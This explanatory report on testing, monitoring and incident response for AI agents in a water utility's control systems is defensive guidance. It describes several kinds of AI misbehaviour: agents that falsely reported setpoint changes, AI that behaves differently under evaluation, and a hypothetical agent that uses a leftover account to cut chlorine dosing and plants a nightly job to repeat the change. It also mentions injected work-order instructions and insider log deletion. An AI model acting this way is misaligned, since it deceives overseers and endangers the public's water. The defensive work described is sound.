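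Vyas and Mercangöz also compared ways of checking the agent's proposals before carrying them out. In one series, the model GPT-5 nano could intervene repeatedly. The plant stopped in nine scenarios without a check, in 11 when the same model reviewed its own proposals, and in five when a simulation projected the effects first. In a second series with fewer decisions, it stopped in seven scenarios without a check, six with self-review and seven with simulation. The researchers ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two stops means little. The results give no reason to rely on a model's review of its own proposals.

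All four models were small. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested more capable ones, including Claude Sonnet-5, on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used since the 1990s. It ran 13 scenarios three times each and compared the models with stronger baselines: basic control loops, full conventional automation, and a fixed script with the same information as the AI.

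The models stabilised almost every disturbance that shut the plant down under basic control. However, full conventional automation also handled the five scenarios designed to endanger the plant, so the AI mainly compensated for control loops that Alhazmi had switched off. In five other scenarios the right decision was to do nothing, and unnecessary intervention was one of the main faults. Test sets for a real plant should therefore include many periods of normal operation.

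The test closest to the water utility is in *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a network with two water sources, three tanks and 92 points of demand. A language model read descriptions of local events and forecast demand on a five-level scale, and a separate machine-learning model controlled the pumps. Pressure was supposed to stay between 20 and 100 pounds per square inch.

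| Controller | Above the upper limit | Below the lower limit | Energy per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 93.5% | 3.1% | 30.0 MWh |
| Machine learning alone | 19.6% | 17.7% | 3.0 MWh |
| Machine learning with six-hour forecasts from a language model | 7.6% | 15.0% | 0.9 MWh |

Wen and colleagues conclude that the combined system is more reliable and more efficient. It clearly outperforms machine learning alone, but it broke the lower pressure limit almost five times as often as the fixed rules did. A utility might well consider this more serious than exceeding the upper limit, because low pressure risks contamination. The fixed rules are also a weak baseline, since they exceeded the upper limit nearly all the time. A utility whose own controls keep pressure within limits would learn little from a comparison with them.

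*PowerBench* (2026) tested leading language models on analysis of electricity grids, not control of them. The models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled with questions about several, and many of their errors came after they had found the right data. An agent that schedules pumps across a town also has to reason about several devices at once.

*Narrow and Deep*, the study of real air-drying equipment, shows what a live trial can add. Agents brought humidity or temperature into the target range in 12 of 14 runs. The safety software refused 25 of their 61 commands, 15 of them because they named a setpoint the agents were not allowed to change. The agents did not know in advance which setpoint was permitted, so the count makes them look more careless than they were. Without the software, though, those commands would have reached the equipment.

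In at least four runs, the agents reported changes they had not made. One sent no commands for over three hours but reported five setpoint changes in that time, four with readings that supposedly confirmed the new value. A tester who relied on the agent's account would have recorded a successful shift, so test results should come from the PLC's records.

### What a digital twin leaves out

A digital twin is a simulation that is updated to match a physical system, so staff can try changes on the twin first. Gartner recommends using a full-scale twin of the systems that support critical infrastructure to test updates and new configurations.

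Much of this is feasible for a water network. EPANET, the free program that Wen and colleagues used, calculates pressures and flows from the layout of pipes, pumps and tanks. If the utility fed it current SCADA readings, it could show within seconds that slowing every pump to 50% would leave the hilltop streets without pressure. Grid companies have similar tools. *RL2Grid* (2025) describes a French simulator that includes the heat limits of power lines, how fast generators can change output, and the delay before a disconnected line can return to service.

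A digital twin can reproduce only what somebody has measured and modelled, so it won't include a valve that a repair crew left half closed or slime growing on a sensor. It also goes out of date whenever the utility replaces a pump and nobody updates the model. The two runs of the air-drying equipment that missed their target both began with a chamber that other researchers had left warm. A simulation that started every run at a normal temperature would not have shown this problem.

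Digital twins will perform worse in a real plant than in published experiments. Alhazmi's simulation is given the disturbance under way and the exact starting values of all 50 variables that describe the plant. He calls this an upper bound on performance, because in a real plant those values have to be estimated from noisy sensors. Vyas and Mercangöz also used an exact copy of the plant.

Their simulation paused the plant's clock while the agent decided what to do, so the results don't show whether it would have acted in time. In one scenario, a failed pump stopped the plant 6.9 minutes after the fault. On the researchers' hardware, the model Qwen3 8B, with a twin to check its proposals, took an average of 5.6 minutes to decide. If detecting the fault took another two minutes, as it did in a separate test of a similar failure, the decision would come too late.

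Digital twins also project only a limited time ahead, so they can miss slower failures. The twin in *OperAItor* projected 30 minutes ahead, but a blocked hydrogen vent took almost three hours to stop the plant. Chlorine problems at the far end of a pipe network can take days to appear.

If the AI and the twin read the same sensors, they can also agree on a wrong answer. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* finds that none of the earlier studies it reviews had corrupted the data shared by the agent and its safety check. The utility should run this test, for example by making the simulated chlorine sensor read 20% too high and checking whether anything detects the error.

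### What 1,000 clean trials prove

Suppose the utility's AI completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of this result would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing three by the number of failure-free trials is a quick way to get the same figure.

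At 200 actions a day, a 0.3% failure rate means about four failures a week. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show that.

| Test result | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at 200 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 trials | 1% | Up to 2 a day |
| No failures in 1,000 trials | 0.3% | Up to 0.6 a day |
| One failure in 1,000 trials | 0.47% | Up to 0.9 a day |
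| No failures in 10,000 trials | 0.03% | Up to one every 17 days |

To show that the AI fails less than once a year, the utility would need about 219,000 trials without a failure, which is three years of work at 200 actions a day. No plant can wait that long. The gateway and the outlet shut-off are so important partly because they let the utility use a model whose failure rate it can't prove is low.

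The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, which is rarely true in a plant. A thousand actions at 200 a day cover only five days. If all five were dry, each action took place under almost the same conditions as the one before. In the worst case, the utility has in effect run five independent trials rather than 1,000, and five trials without a failure leave a failure rate of up to 45% plausible.

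Simulation can easily supply more trials, but they are informative only to the extent that the simulation resembles the plant. If none of ten thousand simulated days includes a dirty sensor, the utility can't learn from them how the system would handle one. It would learn more from 50 days chosen to differ in river quality, demand and equipment faults, although it couldn't use a deliberately chosen set to estimate the failure rate in normal operation.

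### Why tests tell less about agents

If a small predictive model with fixed settings handles a recorded storm correctly today, it will handle the same recording correctly tomorrow. An agent might not, because its language model involves randomness and because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out, the surrounding information also varies.

One successful run of a scenario is therefore weak evidence. If an agent empties a reservoir in 2% of its runs of the hot weekend scenario, it will pass a single test 98% of the time and ten tests in a row 82% of the time. Testers would need 149 runs of that scenario to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

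**Open-ended sequences of actions** make the problem much larger. An agent that picks eight commands in a row from a list of 30 has about 656 billion possible sequences. Testing them all at one per second would take over 20,000 years. Most are absurd or similar to others, so testers don't need to try them all, but they have to guess which ones matter. In *OperAItor*, an agent responded to the blocked hydrogen vent with a series of production cuts and pressure changes. The fault went away, but the changes unbalanced the rest of the plant, which stopped about four hours into the run.

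Testers can judge the state of the plant instead of the individual commands. For the hot weekend, the utility could require that no reservoir falls below 2 metres, no street loses pressure and chlorine stays within its limits, whatever the agent does. Software can check those conditions after every simulated minute.

Supplier updates can make earlier test results obsolete. When a supplier replaces the language model inside an agent, the new model may fail in a scenario that the old one handled, even if it is better on average. The utility should keep a fixed set of test scenarios and rerun them before accepting each update. To do this, it needs a contract that lets it decide when to install updates.

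Repeating the tests need not cost much. The 100 runs with GPT-5 nano in the second *OperAItor* series cost a total of $1.58 in fees to the model's supplier, excluding hardware and development. A larger model would cost more, but the main expense would probably still be building and updating a good simulation. Vyas and Mercangöz note that a newer version of their simulation may produce different scores, so the utility should record which version it used.

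The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that AI may behave differently when it is being evaluated. This is the hardest problem to test for. An agent that recognised the simulated weekend as a test might keep the reservoirs full during it, but take more risks to save electricity in the real plant. Running more simulated weekends would not reveal this, because the agent would behave well in all of them.

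The agencies also say that current evaluations only partly capture real conditions and can overlook critical problems. They recommend testing at different levels of autonomy and varying the timing of tests, the tools available and the presence of other agents. The utility can also remove obvious clues that the agent is being tested, such as a reservoir named "Test 1" or demand figures that are all round numbers. These steps don't prove that the agent behaves the same way outside of tests.

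For that reason the agencies recommend phased deployment, in which an agent gradually gets more access and independence while people keep evaluating it. The utility might let its agent schedule two pumps for a month, then ten, and compare each month's records with the simulation. If the agent lets the plant's reservoirs fall lower than it ever did in tests under similar conditions, staff should remove its write access until they know why.

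## Monitoring for drift and abnormal behaviour

A dosing model that passes every test in spring may be inaccurate by the following winter because conditions have moved away from those in the training data. Engineers call this model drift. CISA and ASD's ACSC mention new kinds of data and changes to the production process as causes. Farmers upstream of the water utility might change their fertiliser, for example, or the utility might replace two pumps. The model would keep producing plausible doses in either case, so someone has to compare its predictions with what happens in the water.

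Many organisations don't monitor their AI systems for drift and abnormal behaviour. TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business* cites a 2025 Pacific.ai survey in which 48% of organisations monitored their AI systems in use for accuracy, drift and misuse. The figure is not specific to industrial plants.

### What to record

CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to log the inputs and outputs of every AI component, and of any other components that rely on it. For each decision by the dosing model, the utility might record:

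- the sensor readings the model received
- the version of the model and its settings
- the setpoint it requested, and whether the command gateway accepted it
- the setpoint the PLC then used
- the chlorine level an hour later

The last two items come from the plant's own equipment. Without them, staff would know what the model output but not what the equipment did in response. One record every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year, which an ordinary office computer can store.

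The agencies also want logs to identify the AI separately from ordinary user and machine accounts. If the model sent its setpoints through the SCADA server's account, nobody could tell whether the model or an operator had set a bad dose. Many older PLCs don't record who sent a command, so the gateway is the natural place to log it.

Office software already offers something similar. Scalzi (2026) explains in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* that Microsoft gives each agent it manages a directory identity with owners, sign-in logs and a risk score. This could suit the assistant that drafts work orders. Scalzi's list of agent types does not include a predictive model on a plant server, so the utility would need its own arrangement for the dosing model.

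Operators also need a **known good state** to compare the records with. At the utility, this would include stored working versions of the model, gateway rules and PLC program, and a description of the plant when it is running well, for example with outlet chlorine between 0.8 and 1.0 milligrams per litre. The **safe operating bounds** are wider, perhaps 0.6 to 1.2. Operators should investigate a reading of 1.1 and act immediately on one of 1.3.

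### Control charts and the return to ordinary control

CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest statistical process control for spotting odd outputs, without explaining it. Factories have used the method since the 1920s. Staff measure something while the process is working well, then calculate the average and standard deviation, a measure of spread. They draw limits three standard deviations above and below the average. If the measurements follow a bell curve, only about one in 370 falls outside the limits by chance.

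The utility could chart the dosing model's errors. Every hour the model predicts the chlorine level at the outlet, and an hour later software compares the prediction with the measurement. Suppose the errors in the trial averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.04 milligrams per litre. The limits are then 0.12 on either side of zero. The utility might choose these responses:

| Signal | How often it would occur by chance | Response |
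|---|---|---|
| One error beyond 0.12 | About every 15 days | An engineer checks the sensors |
| Eight errors in a row on the same side of zero | About every 11 days | An engineer looks for a slow change, such as a new kind of algae |
| Two errors in a row beyond 0.12 | About every 16 years | The PLC's own program takes over dosing |

These frequencies are calculated as if each error were independent of the one before. But a storm lasts for hours and pushes several errors in the same direction, so all three signals would occur more often in practice.

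The utility should consider how much harm a delay could do when it chooses a threshold for returning to ordinary control. With a chlorine target of 0.9, an error slightly above 0.12 still leaves the water safe, so staff can wait an hour for a second reading. An error of 0.5 could leave chlorine at 0.4, so waiting would be a mistake.

The utility should also monitor the model's inputs. If the training data contained no water cloudier than 200 units and a flood brings 600, the model is extrapolating before any error appears on the chart. The PLC's program may do no better, since engineers probably tuned it in the same mild years. In that case, the utility might have to fall back on staff working from laboratory samples.

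The agencies' example applies statistical process control to the downtime that a maintenance model predicts. This would catch a model that suddenly starts predicting extreme values. But a model that had stopped recognising worn bearings, and kept predicting ordinary values, would look stable. Comparing predictions with real failures is a better test, though a slow one. It is also incomplete, because staff who replace a bearing after a warning never learn when it would have failed. They can get some indication by inspecting the old bearing.

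### A pressure reading that rises by 0.01 bar a day

Matt Morris, founder of the consultancy Ghostline Strategies, told Network World that industrial AI can be weak at detecting drift. He questioned whether an AI monitoring a pressure valve would treat a slow change in its normal readings as background noise or recognise it as a possible sign of serious trouble, as an experienced manager would.

Morris gave no figures, but a calculation shows how software can miss the change. Suppose the pressure in one of the utility's mains is normally 10.0 bar and starts to rise by 0.01 bar a day. The software sounds an alarm when the reading is more than 0.5 bar from its average over the past 30 days. The readings in that average are 14.5 days old on average, so it trails today's reading by 14.5 × 0.01, or about 0.15 bar, which is too little to set off the alarm.

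| Day | Reading | Above the 30-day average | Above a fixed reference of 10.0 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.30 bar | 0.145 bar | 0.30 bar |
| 50 | 10.50 bar | 0.145 bar | 0.50 bar |
| 100 | 11.00 bar | 0.145 bar | 1.00 bar |
| 365 | 13.65 bar | 0.145 bar | 3.65 bar |

The rolling alarm never sounds, because the pressure would have to rise more than three times as fast to trigger it. An alarm set 0.5 bar from the fixed reference sounds after about 50 days.

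A model that learns from recent data can make the same mistake. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to keep updating their models with new plant data to improve precision. This is sensible when the river has changed, but it could also teach the model that 11 bar is normal. The utility could keep the original model running without letting it send commands, and investigate when its outputs start to differ from the updated model's.

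A fixed reference causes problems when the plant changes for good reasons. If the utility installs a larger pump and deliberately runs the main at 10.6 bar, software that checks the pressure every minute and reports each result would produce 1,440 false alarms a day until an engineer changed the reference. If staff make a smaller change and run the main at 10.3 bar for the summer, a rise of only 0.2 bar sets off the alarm, while a fall has to reach 0.8 bar.

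Staff may respond by resetting the reference to the current reading every month. This would have the same effect as a rolling average, because the gap would never exceed about 0.3 bar. A reset should therefore require a matching entry in the plant's change records. The records would include the new pump, which accounts for the reading of 10.6 bar, but they would have no entry to account for a slow climb.

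A cumulative sum chart, a method from the 1950s, can detect the drift sooner. Each day the software adds the amount by which the reading exceeds 10.05 bar to a running total, and it sounds an alarm when the total passes 0.5. In this example, it would do so on day 15, when the reading is 10.15 bar. The chart is also more likely to raise a false alarm after a legitimate change. A deliberate move to 10.2 bar would set it off in four days but would not trigger the simpler fixed alarm.

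None of these methods can tell whether the pressure is rising or the gauge is failing. For that, staff need a second gauge.

The utility should use a rolling alarm for sudden changes and a fixed one for slow changes. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest that as an operator's processes mature, software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns. Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, which sell anomaly detection products, were among the contributors to the guidance. Anomaly detection can find complicated faults that no single limit would catch, but a detector that learns from recent data could miss Morris's drift. Operators should use it alongside their fixed limits.

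### One real fault among 1,440 false alarms

Sensitive monitoring can also fail by producing too many alarms. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms distract operators and can cause further mistakes or unnecessary shutdowns. Buyers should compare false alarms with real faults before choosing a product, and this comparison matters even more when a detector runs every minute.

Suppose a detector checks a pump every minute and wrongly reports a fault in 1% of checks. At 1,440 checks a day, it raises about 14 false alarms a day, or about 1,440 over 100 days. If the pump has one real fault in that time and the detector raises one correct alarm, staff must find it among about 1,441. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take about 240 hours, and staff would probably give up long before they finished.

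Two widely used references on alarms, the engineering association EEMUA's publication 191 and the ISA-18.2 standard, treat about 150 alarms a day, or roughly one every ten minutes, as acceptable for one control-room operator. They put the most an operator can manage at about 300. One detector with about 14 false alarms a day is well within these limits, but detectors on all 20 of the utility's pumps would produce 288, before counting ordinary alarms.

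These limits measure workload, not accuracy, so a control room could meet them even if nearly all its alarms were false. The definition of an alarm in ISA-18.2 is more helpful, because it covers only events that require a timely response from the operator. A message that Pump 7 looks slightly unusual usually doesn't require one, so it belongs on the maintenance team's list for the morning.

The utility can also change the detector:

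| Change | False alarms in 100 days | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,440 | Staff stop paying attention |
| Check once an hour | 24 | Up to an hour's delay |
| Require two independent detectors to agree | About 14 | If each catches 90% of faults, together they catch 81% |
| Make the detector less sensitive, with a 0.01% false-alarm rate | About 14 | It may miss small faults |

Hourly checks are enough for a bearing that wears out over months but too slow for a burst pipe, which an ordinary pressure limit will catch. Two detectors that read the same faulty sensor are not independent, so they would perform worse than the table suggests.

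The utility should also require stronger evidence to return the plant to ordinary control than to send a message. If every alarm from this detector triggered the fallback, the plant would switch controllers 14 times a day for no reason.

### Normal steps that empty a reservoir

An AI agent can cause harm even when each step it takes is normal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may chain actions in sequences nobody anticipated, which can turn a minor error into a major problem.

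For example, at 02:00 the utility's agent saves electricity by stopping the pump that fills Reservoir B. At 02:30 it opens a valve so that Reservoir B also supplies the next district. At 03:00 it starts flushing an old water main. It does each of these things most weeks.

At 03:00 the reservoir holds 1,800 cubic metres and nothing is flowing in. Its usual customers take 100 cubic metres an hour, the next district takes 150 and the flushing takes 50, so the reservoir will be empty by 09:00. Any one of the three changes (the stopped inflow, the supply to the next district or the flushing) would alone have left at least 12 hours to notice.

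A detector that checks commands one at a time would find nothing wrong. The utility could instead use software that projects reservoir levels from current flows and raises an alert if any reservoir will be empty within seven hours. The alert would come at 03:00, regardless of which commands caused the problem.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend comparing an agent's behaviour with rules or a baseline, and pausing the agent when it does something unusual. However, a baseline drawn from recent behaviour can drift along with the agent. The CIO.com article *Agentic AI systems don't fail suddenly* (2026) argues that agents change gradually as people update models, refine prompts and add tools, and that risk can build for months before anyone sees a failure. If the utility's agent let the reservoirs fall one centimetre lower each week, each change would look normal against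 a baseline taken from the previous month, but after a year the levels would be about half a metre lower. Records from the agent's first supervised trial would make a better baseline.

The agencies also suggest keeping a fixed reference of approved goals, which software would compare with an agent's current objectives before the agent acts. If the utility approved "keep the town supplied at the lowest cost" and the agent's plan includes only the cost, the software could stop the agent. This check depends on the agent stating its objectives accurately.

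### Logs that an agent cannot change

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and can write to files across a company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. At the utility, a similar request could erase the record of who changed the chlorine dose.

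The agencies advise organisations to run agents where they cannot write to logs, and to hold any request to delete records until a person approves it. An agent still needs to report its own steps, so the utility could give it a separate log where it can add entries but not change existing ones, while the gateway and the PLC keep their own records.

The agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems that check the agent's reports against the system's logs. The experiment in *Narrow and Deep* supports this recommendation, because one agent reported five setpoint changes it had never made. The utility's software could compare the agent's reports with the PLC's records and flag any change that appears in only one of them. An unreported change would be more worrying than a reported change that never happened, since it has already affected the plant.

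The agencies acknowledge that agents produce large, repetitive logs in which it is hard to find anything meaningful. An agent that takes 400 actions a day, each leaving 20 pages of instructions, data and reasoning, would add 8,000 pages to the log every day. The utility could give staff a searchable one-line summary of each action and keep the full text for investigators.

The monitoring also needs testing. In their October 2026 practices, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency list validating and securing monitors as a separate task from monitoring for unexpected activity. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, but say they may also apply to organisations that deploy them. Once a month, a technician at the utility could make a test gauge read 0.6 bar too high and check that the alarm reaches the control room.

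More detailed US advice may follow. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

### Explanations and causes

When staff find a strange dose in the log, they will want to know why the model set it, but Wam Voster of Gartner says modern models often resemble "black boxes". CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish explainability (the reasons for a single decision) from transparency (how the whole system works). The agencies encourage operators to explore tools for both and, where possible, to choose models that people can understand. But they note that these tools are meant for developers, and call it "an open question" whether the techniques would be adequate for OT.

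A common tool for predictive models estimates how much each input affected the result. It might attribute a chlorine increase of 0.20 milligrams per litre to cloudiness (0.15), temperature (0.03) and acidity (0.02). An engineer would then know to check the cloudiness sensor. However, the tool can't show whether the readings match conditions in the river. If slime on the sensor caused the high reading, the tool would still attribute the increase to cloudiness. The estimates are also less reliable when several inputs change together, as river readings often do after rain.

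A language model's explanation is harder to trust because the model generates it as it does any other text. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models test questions with hints about the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models may do better, but staff cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is complete.

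The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend software that flags differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. Suppose the utility's agent slows Pump 3 and explains that the reservoir is nearly full. Software can reject that explanation at once if the reservoir is only 62% full. If it is 97% full, the statement is true but may not be why the agent slowed the pump. The agent might have been following a contractor's note in a work order. Engineers could simulate the decision several times with the note and several times without it. If the agent slows the pump only when the note is present, the note is the likely cause.

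Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) argues that existing incident detection methods do not adequately handle AI decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. It warns that organisations may then fail to grasp how far an incident has spread and may suspend entire systems unnecessarily. A utility that couldn't tell whether its model, gateway or sensor had caused a bad dose might disconnect all three and the SCADA system, leaving staff to run the plant by hand.

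For chlorine dosing, the utility can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a simpler model. A formula based on water flow, cloudiness, temperature and acidity would let an engineer recalculate any dose with a calculator. It might save less chlorine than a neural network, but the utility can measure the difference in a trial, then decide whether the neural network's extra savings justify doses it may not be able to explain to an inspector.

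## Responding to and reporting AI incidents

Staff have to correct an unusual chlorine dose within minutes, and may have to report it within days, even if they cannot explain it. Most utilities already have one plan for equipment failures and another for cyber attacks, but an incident in which an AI changes a dose by itself may not fit either.

### What to add to existing plans

CISA and ASD's ACSC consider incidents inevitable, even for careful operators. They want procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI, and they want existing plans to cover the ways it can fail and what to do if someone attacks it.

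The utility's dosing model could fail by sending no output, repeating an old setpoint, or sending a plausible but wrong dose. The right replacement depends on the failure. The PLC's own dosing program can take over if the model stops sending output, but if a dirty sensor has given the model bad readings, staff would have to set the dose from hand samples until they had cleaned the sensor.

An attack can make the usual fallback unsafe. If an intruder has tampered with the model's training data, last week's backup of the model may be affected too. Staff would need a copy from before the intruder got in, and would have to check that the intruder had not also changed the PLC's program.

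The agencies leave the detailed steps to each operator because every sector has its own safety procedures. Saul (2026), who leads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advised organisations to draw up a "containment decision tree" in advance. It should show what they can isolate without breaking production and what harm could result from doing nothing. A utility needs to know both because disconnecting the wrong machine could cut off a town's water.

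### Ten practices in five stages

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent acts outside its instructions. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents and only "may also apply to deployers", so a utility has to work out what each one means in a plant.

| Stage | Practices | What the water utility might do |
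|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational and staff readiness | Limit the agent's access, write down its task, hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Compare the agent's reports with the PLC's records, test the alarms |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down undesired activity | Copy the logs, cut the agent's write access |
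| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before restart | Show that the agent can no longer make the change |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly | Tell the supplier, the regulator and the town |

Much of the advice on preparation suits a plant. The agencies recommend a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with software to enforce them. The utility's policy might require the gateway to block the pump scheduler's account and alert the control room if the scheduler sends a command to anything except a pump. The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, which plant engineers rarely expect of software they have bought.

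Other advice suits a laboratory better than a utility. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning computers that an organisation sets up for one task and then discards, but a PLC stays in service for 15 years. They also suggest using AI to probe an organisation's controls, but only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. The utility could therefore do this only on a test bench, not on the live plant.

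The agencies want organisations to score the severity of incidents, but leave the scoring method to future work. A water utility could score each incident by its effect on the water: whether the agent only attempted a change, whether the change took effect, and whether unsafe water left the plant.

### What counts as a control incident

NIST and its partners define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without being told to, and those actions breach the limits its operator set on its task or weaken human oversight. The limits can be implicit, so a change to the chlorine can count even if the utility never explicitly prohibited it. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

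A control incident originates with the AI, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. Treating the AI as the source is a change for NIST, whose existing incident response guide deals with cybersecurity. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a May presentation by Nelson of NIST, used a working definition in which the AI was the victim or target. The idea of an AI incident without an attacker dates back to at least 2021, when In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, listed "unauthorized decisions" among unintentional AI failures in a white paper.

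The harm does not have to involve data. The agencies' examples include agents that move physical actuators without authorisation, make payments or contact outsiders. In a plant, a dosing pump can hurt people while every computer works normally and no information leaks, so a definition limited to information systems could miss such an event.

| Event at the water utility | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
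|---|---|---|
| A dirty sensor leads the dosing model to choose too low a dose | No, the model did its own job badly | No |
| An intruder falsifies the sensor reading | No | Yes |
| An attacker hides an instruction in a work order, and the agent slows a pump | Not primarily, because an attacker directed it | Yes |
| A pump-scheduling agent changes the chlorine dose unprompted | Yes | Probably, if it broke a security policy |
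| The gateway blocks the same change | Probably a near miss | Perhaps, as a threatened breach of policy |

The fourth event can count as both because NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident includes violations of security and acceptable use policies. The first counts as neither, although it may be the most likely of the five. For that event, the utility has to rely on the failure plan that CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend.

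The confused deputy is hard to classify under this definition. When a contractor's work order leads the agent to speed up Pump 3, the contractor is neither the agent's operator nor an attacker, so the action seems to count as uninstructed even though the agent did what someone asked.

When an incident starts, staff will rarely know which row of the table applies, so they have to contain the problem before they classify it.

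### One night at the water utility

An agent schedules the utility's pumps to save electricity. All its commands should pass through the command gateway, which lets this agent change only pump speeds. But last month an engineer tested automatic dosing and forgot to delete the test account, which can write directly to the dosing PLC. At 01:10 the agent finds the account and lowers the chlorine setpoint from 0.9 to 0.5 milligrams per litre, apparently to save money. An alarm sounds at 01:30, and the control-room operator tests a water sample by hand to rule out a faulty sensor.

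**Containment.** If the operator types 0.9 back in, the agent may lower the setpoint again. The operator therefore blocks both of the agent's accounts first, then returns dosing to the PLC's own program. The agent was also running the pumps, so conventional controls have to take them over gradually. The outlet valve stays open because the water, though below its target, is above the 0.3 limit at which the valve closes, and closing it would drain the reservoirs. The operator leaves the AI that detects pump faults running because it has no connection to the problem.

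All this is done by 02:10, an hour after the change. At 100 litres a second, up to 360 cubic metres of under-dosed water have left the plant. If four-fifths of the chlorine disappears on the way to the last houses, their water will contain 0.10 milligrams per litre instead of 0.18. Staff can add chlorine at a reservoir and take samples along the route for the next two days.

Cutting an AI agent's connections and pausing it preserves evidence better than shutting it down, because its working memory can vanish when its program ends. Staff then save the agent's instructions, its model version, the documents it read, the commands it sent, and the account, gateway and PLC records. The supplier may hold more records and delete them on a schedule, so the utility should immediately ask it to keep them.

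The SANS Institute asks organisations whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their evidence, or could say only that they had found no sign of tampering. To prove it, the utility can calculate a digital fingerprint of each file when it copies the file, and store the copies where nobody can alter them. SANS also asks what would happen if an AI provider refused to process the evidence during an incident. A utility that plans to search its logs with a commercial model needs another way to search them.

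None of this should delay the correction of the dose. Writing down the wrong setpoint before replacing it takes a few seconds.

**Affected settings.** Staff list every setting that either account could change, rather than those the agent reports having changed, and compare them with the plant's known good state. Suppose nine of 340 settings differ, and seven of those match approved changes. The other two are the chlorine setpoint and a timed job, created by the agent, that would lower the setpoint every night at 01:10. If staff corrected only the setpoint, the town would receive under-dosed water again the next night. NIST and its partners tell organisations to look for persistence mechanisms like this job before an incident as well.

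**Restart.** The return of normal chlorine readings is not a good enough reason to reconnect the agent. The utility could set these conditions:

- Staff have deleted the test account and shown on a test bench that the agent cannot write to the dosing PLC.
- Every setting matches the known good state or an approved change.
- The agent has gone through a simulation of the same night 29 times without trying to change the chlorine.
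- For the first month the agent only gives advice.
- The executive responsible for water quality has approved the restart in writing.

The 29 simulations would probably reveal a fault that appears in one run out of ten but could easily miss a rarer one, so blocking the agent's access to the PLC matters more than the replay. Adding "never change the chlorine" to the agent's instructions is worthwhile but does not remove its ability to do so. The utility may never learn why the agent acted as it did, but it can still restart safely if the agent can no longer repeat the action.

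### Who must report, and when

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but its reporting duties start only when CISA's final rule takes effect. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule was still under White House review on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, CISA can require reports only from federal civilian agencies.

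Under the rule, operators would have to report a qualifying incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The U.S. Code also requires them to send updates promptly when they learn something substantially new. The 2024 proposal would cover water systems serving more than 3,300 people, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). The final text is not public, and the law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that it is unclear how much CISA has changed.

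It is also unclear whether the rule would apply to an agent with no attacker behind it. Covington (2024), another law firm, says the proposal covers events that actually jeopardise an information system or its information "without lawful authority". The utility could argue that it gave the agent lawful access to its network. A regulator could reply that the access was for running pumps and the agent had no authority over the chlorine.

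According to a summary on JD Supra, the proposal excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith while carrying out a specific request from the system's owner. This exclusion might cover a supplier's technician who accidentally misconfigured a PLC. It would apply less clearly to the agent, since nobody had asked it to change the dose. *CIRCIA*, a briefing for the US Congress (Jaikaran, 2024), describes the proposal as one for businesses that are "victims of cyberattacks", which suggests that the proposal's drafters were not thinking of an operator's own software.

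The incident would also have to be serious enough to report. One of the proposal's tests is a serious effect on the safety and resiliency of operational systems, according to Ampere Industrial Security's *Reporting Cyber Incidents under DHS CIRCIA’s Proposed Rulemaking*. An hour of low chlorine might not meet that test. A near miss would not count, because the proposal covers only actual effects.

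Drinking-water law is clearer because the duty to report depends on water quality, whatever caused the problem. A utility that treats river water must tell its state regulator by the end of the next business day if chlorine in the water entering its pipes falls below 0.2 milligrams per litre.

Under the European Union's NIS2 directive, an incident is an event that compromises data or the services that networks and information systems provide. The definition does not mention an attacker, and operators must say in their first warning whether they suspect a malicious act, so the directive also covers incidents without one. Operators must report an incident only if it is significant, meaning that it causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. They may report near misses voluntarily.

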